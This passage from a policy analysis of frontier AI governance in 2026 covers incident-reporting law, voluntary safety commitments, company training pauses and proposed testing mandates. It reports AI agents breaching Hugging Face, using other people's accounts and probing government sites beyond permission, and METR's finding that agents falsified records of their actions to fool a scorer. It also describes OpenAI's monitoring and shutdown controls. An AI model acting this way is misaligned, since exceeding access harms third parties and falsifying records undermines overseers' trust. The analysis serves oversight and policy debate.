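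California told reporters that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to Pho. The law's wording helps explain why. Two of its four incident categories require death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another requires harm on a catastrophic scale. Hugging Face lost credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code, which is serious for a company but far below that scale.

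The remaining category, deception of the developer, comes closest to applying. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful but minor falsification. The test was meant to measure hacking, so SB 53's exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer they thought would mark them down, and it is hard to show that this "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe. California's conclusion is therefore reasonable on the wording of the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the wording and says Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto a broader bill two years earlier.

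The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that EU reporting rules may not cover the internal research prototype, which carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part. Its agents ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data into a public dataset. Bastians and Herbosch may therefore be right that the breach was reportable, but a report confined to GPT-5.6 Sol would omit most of the attack. A rule that applies only to released models also does not cover the period when a developer is testing its most capable models with the safeguards off.

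CIRCIA would have required the victim to report, but in both cases only OpenAI had the information the victim lacked. Hugging Face could have reported an intrusion by 16 July, but not who was responsible. Services Australia could not have reported anything before September, when it learned of the breach.

### What would count as an incident

A rule based on loss of containment, requiring developers to report within 72 hours whenever an agent reached a system it had no permission to use, even if it did no harm, would have caught the problem much earlier. If the deadline ran from the internal team's observation around 26 May, a report would have been due by about 29 May, three weeks before the Medicare breach and nearly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Australia's recommendation moves toward such a rule, because "misaligned behaviour" can happen without a victim. The report would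 have helped only if the recipient had understood it and could have made OpenAI stop or contain the tests. SB 53 does not require California to do either.

Incident totals depend on what counts as one incident. OpenAI treats the attack on Hugging Face as a single incident, although about 700 agents took part and used four accounts on other services. It treats an episode in May, when agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts, as separate and unconnected. The Rapid Review mentions comparable incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed outside Australia, and expects more. Nobody can fairly compare the two companies' totals while each chooses its own definition of an incident and decides how thoroughly to search its records.

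The number of cases could also become large. If an agent entered a system without permission in one run in ten million, a search of a billion runs would find 100 cases. An authority could handle these if the developer grouped cases with a common cause into one report and gave the number of runs it had searched. A single report, weeks before the main attack, would then have covered both the agents that used Hugging Face accounts in May and the unauthorised internet access that the team observed.

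## Voluntary commitments by AI companies and how far they were kept

OpenAI stopped some of its model training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, partly because of a policy it had written itself. No law required it to stop. AI companies have published many such promises since 2023. A promise can change what a company does only if it is specific enough to break, outsiders can find out when the company breaks it, and the company faces consequences for breaking it.

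The chance of discovery matters as much as the cost. Suppose a promise costs $20 million to keep, and breaking it would cost $100 million in lost customers and staff if people found out. A company that cared only about money would keep the promise if it thought the chance of discovery was above 20 percent. If nobody outside the company can check, that chance may be close to zero, and even a very large penalty has little effect.

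Anthropic's chief executive relies heavily on recruitment to press rivals to adopt responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees who joined because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that rivals almost always take more interest in the practice after a few people do this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The essay's opening argument gives no figures, and Amodei is describing his own company's influence. The method also works only for practices that job candidates can see.

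Several senior safety staff left OpenAI before its August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

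- test their models adversarially, with outside help
- share information about dangers with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people identify AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

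The July version of the commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so on a literal reading, a company that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals had committed to nothing. The White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, became the first to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already suggested that developers set thresholds in advance and be prepared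 to pause if the matching safeguards were not in place.

By March 2025, 20 companies had signed the commitments and 12 of them had published a framework. The framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was only a draft, and the company missed its own May deadline for finishing it.

It is harder to tell whether a company follows its framework, and most of the early evidence came from the companies themselves. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an account of its own progress. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the company's practices alongside the related promises.

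### What companies could show

The most detailed check of the White House commitments is Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

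The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies showed that they did |
| Help people identify AI-generated sound and images | Average score of 92 percent |
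| Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities | Average score of 34 percent |
| Protect model weights | Average score of 17 percent; 11 companies scored zero |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Help citizens understand the technology | No company |

Companies did best where the promise suited their business, as describing what a model can do also advertises it. The 92 percent score overstates their performance, because half the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, and many of those got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result for any of the eight commitments.

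A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. If the companies' statements about protecting model weights are true, the real figure is at least 17 percent and could be much higher. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. But public documents showed at least one company meeting each security criterion, so Wang and colleagues think the others could safely disclose more.

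Scoring companies on what they disclose can also make them look better than they are. The researchers did not check published statements against what happened inside the companies, and they gave credit for good steps even if a company also did something that contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

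The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, but the Forum's members are also large developers that were already used to publishing safety documents. A better test would compare what each company did before and after it signed.

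### How good the frameworks are

In December 2025 Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria based on risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices from every other framework would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit for tolerable risk or clearly specified which capabilities would make the company pause development, which makes it hard for outsiders to say that a company has broken its promise.

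The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its highest grade that month was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both assessments came before the companies changed their frameworks in 2026. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference was still calling for ways to check, compare and track safety commitments. It found most of the 24 countries it assessed relatively weak on verification and compliance.

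### Promises that companies changed

Google agreed in 2023 to publish safety information about significant new models. It did not withdraw that commitment, but it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report several weeks later. Google called the early release experimental, a category the commitment did not mention.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI made the framework more conditional in April 2025. According to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

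In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. The change came in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported. Anthropic argued that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

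The argument is reasonable if the company that stops is more careful than the others. But every company can use it by pointing to the others. A promise to stop is also most useful when a company has a strong commercial reason to continue, which is when this argument would allow the company to break it.

Companies have also tightened their rules. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause the work if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within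 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies also stopped some of their training, which costs them more than publishing a document.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| By 1 September | Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks |
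| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI's first pause is the best example of a company keeping a written promise. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that point while it worked out further safeguards. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without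 a person guiding each step.

The framework was probably not the only reason for OpenAI's new safeguards. The company told reporters that they were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach specifically, but in its statement it listed the breach first of the two developments that made the work urgent. OpenAI also set the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and decided which safeguards were good enough, while it was rewriting the framework.

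Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to halt, but it still paused some training after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). That year's incidents therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the written promises.

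Outsiders could not have followed these pauses as they happened. On 14 August Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Judging by the dates it gave later, its training pause was probably under way at the time. The statement and the pause are consistent if the company was using the pause to put safeguards in place, but nobody outside the company could have checked this.

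Accounts of OpenAI's second pause also differ. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September and links it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

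OpenAI has since changed how it approves its own work. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, although its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI therefore has the beginnings of a safety case regime, but it still both writes and judges the safety documentation. The outside assessors it admitted in November can examine parts of this system but have no power to stop a run.

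### What a six-week delay achieves

In November, Anthropic decided to delay the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work. It says no incident prompted the decision. It also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

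Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The median estimate from forecasters at the AI Futures Project is that the delay will make dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later, which is about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

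The effect is so small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues, and the run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime. A waiting period slows the research itself, because it delays each new model's help with the next one.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
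| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland openly favours a much longer slowdown. The longer wait is also modelled generously, as if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. But Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because a six-week delay may be expensive for Anthropic and still barely change when the world has to deal with dangerous systems. The delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents the theft of a model, which a forecast of arrival dates does not measure.

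The announcement also raised doubts about whether the pause was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would now move on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. An outside evaluator with access to the company's computing records could settle the question more reliably.

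### Two older industries

The chemical industry introduced Responsible Care in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American companies adopted it in 1988. Members of the American trade association agreed to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other risks. In the early years they assessed their own compliance, and the association had no explicit penalties for members that did badly.

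In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox used official data on toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their type of business were more likely to be members, and members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. A programme without penalties can attract companies that are more interested in the reputation it gives them than in meeting its requirements.

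Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent but reduced accidents by more than half. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. Companies may keep promises fairly well if they would suffer most of the harm from breaking them. Theft of model weights would hurt an AI company directly, so the very low score for protecting weights may partly reflect secrecy about security measures.

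The American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies, and gives the plant a rating. The ratings are not public, but INPO has presented them to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer uses them in setting premiums. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one around 2000. The government tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO can take only part of the credit.

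INPO needed the regulator's help with its worst cases. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top two executives left.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
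|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Mostly self-assessment | Regular visits to every plant | Outside evaluators at some companies, by invitation |
| Penalties | None in the programme | Pressure from other chief executives; higher insurance costs | No industry penalty; possible loss of staff, customers and reputation |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Regulators enforced pollution law, but not the industry's codes | A regulator that can shut a reactor | Voluntary federal review of new models |
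| Effect of one company's failure on the others | Damage to the industry's reputation | A share of the bill for a major accident, and a threat to every reactor | Pressure for regulation, but also a chance to win customers |

Frontier AI resembles early Responsible Care more than INPO. Inspection has improved most, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both given evaluators access, but they can still choose which evaluators get it. The federal review has added little pressure so far. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that when OpenAI slowed Astra's release, companies still did not know how long a review would take, and the government's framework did not define which models counted as state of the art. In September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The threat of federal law has grown since the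 November elections, and this may help explain why companies are making more promises now.

Competition is another obstacle, one that INPO largely avoided. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so a company lost few customers by helping another or shutting a reactor for repairs. AI companies compete directly and can lose their lead if they pause. Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. An AI version of INPO would need penalties large enough to outweigh the advantage of continuing while others pause, and probably a regulator to deal with companies that refused to join.

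### What voluntary action does well

Voluntary action can be faster than regulation. OpenAI announced its pause 11 days after it said that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, while most of the EU's standards for high-risk AI are still unfinished more than three years after the Commission requested them.

Developers also know things that legislators don't. OpenAI's new monitoring system examines a model's internal activity for every fragment of text the model produces, then passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. A regulator would have struggled to design that in advance. Most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still hypothetical, so the company needed to be able to revise it. But the same freedom allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to weaken earlier promises.

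*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the reasoning behind Anthropic's revised policy, argues that a safety practice becomes easier to require by law once many developers have adopted it, even if none of them made an unbreakable promise. Their experience can show legislators what is practical, and the law can then make existing practice the minimum legal requirement.

The leading companies now keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary commitments. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go further than the law requires. In May, OpenAI (2026) put the parts of its approach relevant to Californian and EU rules into a separate Frontier Governance Framework. Its voluntary framework still covers the practices that go beyond the law, and OpenAI can weaken those whenever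 it decides that competition requires it.

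## Laws that make testing and disclosure compulsory for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI published its framework in May 2026, and California can fine the company for ignoring it. OpenAI also has a separate, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it can change at any time. The EU also requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and three bills in the US Congress would let the government block a release.

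### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 covers anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that these duties apply to five to eight companies.

*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not prescribe these practices, so a company that hires no outside assessors could arguably comply by stating that it uses none.

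The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model it must publish a transparency report that gives the intended uses, the restrictions, and summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

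SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. This ban probably makes companies more careful than the framework duty does, because it also covers what they say in interviews and blog posts.

Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause sets no fine for those that don't.

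SB 53 penalises a company for breaking rules it wrote itself, so publishing a precise framework is riskier than publishing a vague one. Outside pressure or a minimum standard would have to counteract this incentive to be vague, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version follows California's approach, drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, with specialist staff to read what developers submit.

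Illinois requires an outside audit, while California and New York do not. An audit helps because the public can't see most breaches of a company's framework. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own rules would have to pass one that followed poor rules.

### The first alleged breach

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In its framework, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and place the model in one of three risk tiers for each, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of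 them.

OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It says the newer document explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements.

That reply works better for some dangers than for others. OpenAI publicly rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, so a missing tier leaves little unknown there. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach made most urgent. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary of any assessment it made of that danger, and if it made none, it seems to have broken its own framework. OpenAI may have an unpublished answer, but the complaint is specific and anyone can check the documents.

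California had apparently taken no public action by early December. Even if a court counted all 12 missing tiers as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $12 million.

The table compares the largest possible fines for a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover that breaks one rule for 60 days. It assumes that following the rule would have cost $20 million. The last column shows how likely the full fine would have to be for a company that cared only about fines to comply.

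| Rule | Largest fine | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | $60 million | 33 percent |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $600 million | 3 percent |

Courts and regulators seldom impose the maximum penalty, so actual penalties would give developers less reason to comply. The state laws therefore rely mostly on public embarrassment, which depends on groups like the Midas Project reading the documents developers publish.

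### Required evaluation in the EU

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 53, the Act requires adversarial testing even if the developer's own framework leaves it out.

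A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail about testing that the Act leaves out. Signatories define in advance which risks they will accept, and explain in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, why each model's risks are acceptable. They also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign, but companies that don't sign still have the legal duties and must show another way of meeting them.

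These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need permission to release a model, so the Commission normally acts after people have started using it.

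Enforcement has so far consisted mainly of questions, such as those sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in November about incidents. Bastians and Herbosch, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, report that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about an incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. Bastians and Herbosch think legal uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and they recommend a broader reading. A fine would be hard to defend while that uncertainty lasts, so the Commission should resolve it before imposing one.

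The EU is unusual in requiring developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues found no other binding duty to evaluate in the 20 jurisdictions they examined, which exclude the United States and China. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

### Approval and the power to block

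The US government influences when some models are released, although no statute requires its approval. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress treats that green light as government approval in practice.

In August a group of senators asked the administration which laws it was relying on and which officials decided whether a model could be released (Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also asked whether it would use export controls to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States. These questions are reasonable even for someone who wants more government control, because without a published standard a developer can't know what it has to prove, and the public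 can't tell whether a decision was made for safety or as a political favour.

Three bills would give the government explicit powers, but none has become law. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
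| Who examines the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| Requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The original FRONTIER Act from July, which had a Republican co-sponsor, would instead have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier developers.

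Under the July version, an auditor would check whether a large developer followed its own framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the framework was good enough (Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). This second check addresses the main weakness of the Californian approach.

The SAFE AI Act would cover models before internal use as well as before release, so it could have applied to the research prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require limits on how fast a company's models improve, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to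 start. The text is still open to comment, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Meanwhile, the administration has a nonbinding accord with the leading companies, according to a Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company that misses the December deadline would face no legal penalty. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, the audits will have the same weakness as Gujarat's.

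### Plans to change the law

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that "could bypass" an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that no major AI company had previously asked for changes to the law, which OpenAI once opposed.

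This would be an improvement because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, not for a prototype that stays inside the company. The word "could" in the definition might also include near misses. But the definition suits the breaches of 2026 better than an attack on infrastructure. It might not cover an agent that broke into a water company and changed the chlorine dose without reading anything confidential. Extending the definition to agents that interfere with how a system operates would cover such cases.

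Australia plans to combine disclosure with required evaluation. On 10 November, the day it released the Medicare review's recommendations, the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country:

- maintain security controls during development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- permit independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
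- publish safety and security frameworks
- follow standards that the government will update as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce Australia's six planned duties with significant penalties, but the government has given no amounts and no date for the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The duty to permit evaluations matters most, because independent evaluators now usually need an invitation. Its value will depend on whether the regulator or the company chooses the evaluator, and whether the evaluator can see unreleased models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) says the duty covers companies' "AI models", which leaves it unclear whether unreleased models are included.

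The British government has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other, but has not made testing compulsory. In 2024 the Conservative government argued that binding rules introduced too early could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly and hold back innovation. Before winning that year's election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not passed them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

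The concern about outdated rules is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason not to require access, because a law could oblige developers to give AISI access and let it choose the tests. Waiting for other countries is also risky, because AISI now relies on companies' goodwill and might lose access just when a company has something to hide.

### Can a government do the testing?

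Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, supports mandatory vetting before release but considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, that budget would pay for 50 specialists and nothing else. Computing could also take a large share of the budget, since METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of free model access in their short investigation at OpenAI.

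*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) raises the same problem about a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June, which would require evaluation but give no power to block. Such a requirement binds companies only as far as CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint about the July bill.

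One answer is to license private organisations to carry out the assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let the government hand them over gradually as a private market develops, provided it approves the assessors and keeps the power to act when they fail. That seems right, but a regulator also needs enough technical staff to notice such failures. The FAA's delegation to Boeing went wrong partly because key agency engineers did not understand the system they were supposed to supervise.

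A related objection is that nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model well enough to decide whether it is safe. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for private verifiers over a government laboratory because "the tests don't exist yet". It defends the Obernolte-Trahan bill, under which verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block its release.

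Competition might produce better tests, but verifiers could also compete by being lenient. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the June draft would have given them a liability shield. The shield would have protected verifiers from developers suing over bad results, but it would also have removed one of the penalties for careless work. The regulator could reduce the danger with reforms like those in Gujarat.

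The immaturity of current tests is a stronger reason to doubt a passing result than to oppose mandatory testing. If a model breaks into a real company's systems during an evaluation, the government learns something useful, even though a clean result would have proved little. A law could therefore require testing now and let the regulator act on clear evidence of danger, without describing any model as certified.

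*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. They propose that companies disclose how they manage risk and that public bodies be given the means to check. They see SB 53 as a first step, and say California must strengthen its evaluation system and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 gives the state no routine power to test a model, so disclosure is currently much better developed than verification.

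### Whose law reaches the developer?

Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of development at the global frontier. A Californian rule does not bind a Chinese laboratory, and a developer might move some work elsewhere.

The usual reply is that a large market can set conditions for entry, but Schwab and colleagues report disagreement about how far this works. Some argue that the EU's rules change little elsewhere, because a company can train a single model and prepare fuller documents only for Europe. Others argue that the rules have wider effects, because the safety measures in the EU code apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would cost too much. The argument for wider effects is more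 convincing for tests and safeguards built into the model, but less so for paperwork and for filters that a company can turn off by country.

Controlling access to its market gives a government little power over a developer that does not want to sell there, or over anyone who downloads a model's weights. Koonin's objection is therefore strongest against using national law as protection from every dangerous model, and much weaker against regulating OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are based in the United States and sell in Europe.

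### Smaller firms and regulatory capture

These laws use thresholds to spare smaller companies the cost of compliance. The FRONTIER Act of July had three tiers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

| Developer | Threshold, in addition to 10²⁶ operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Transparency reports and incident reporting |
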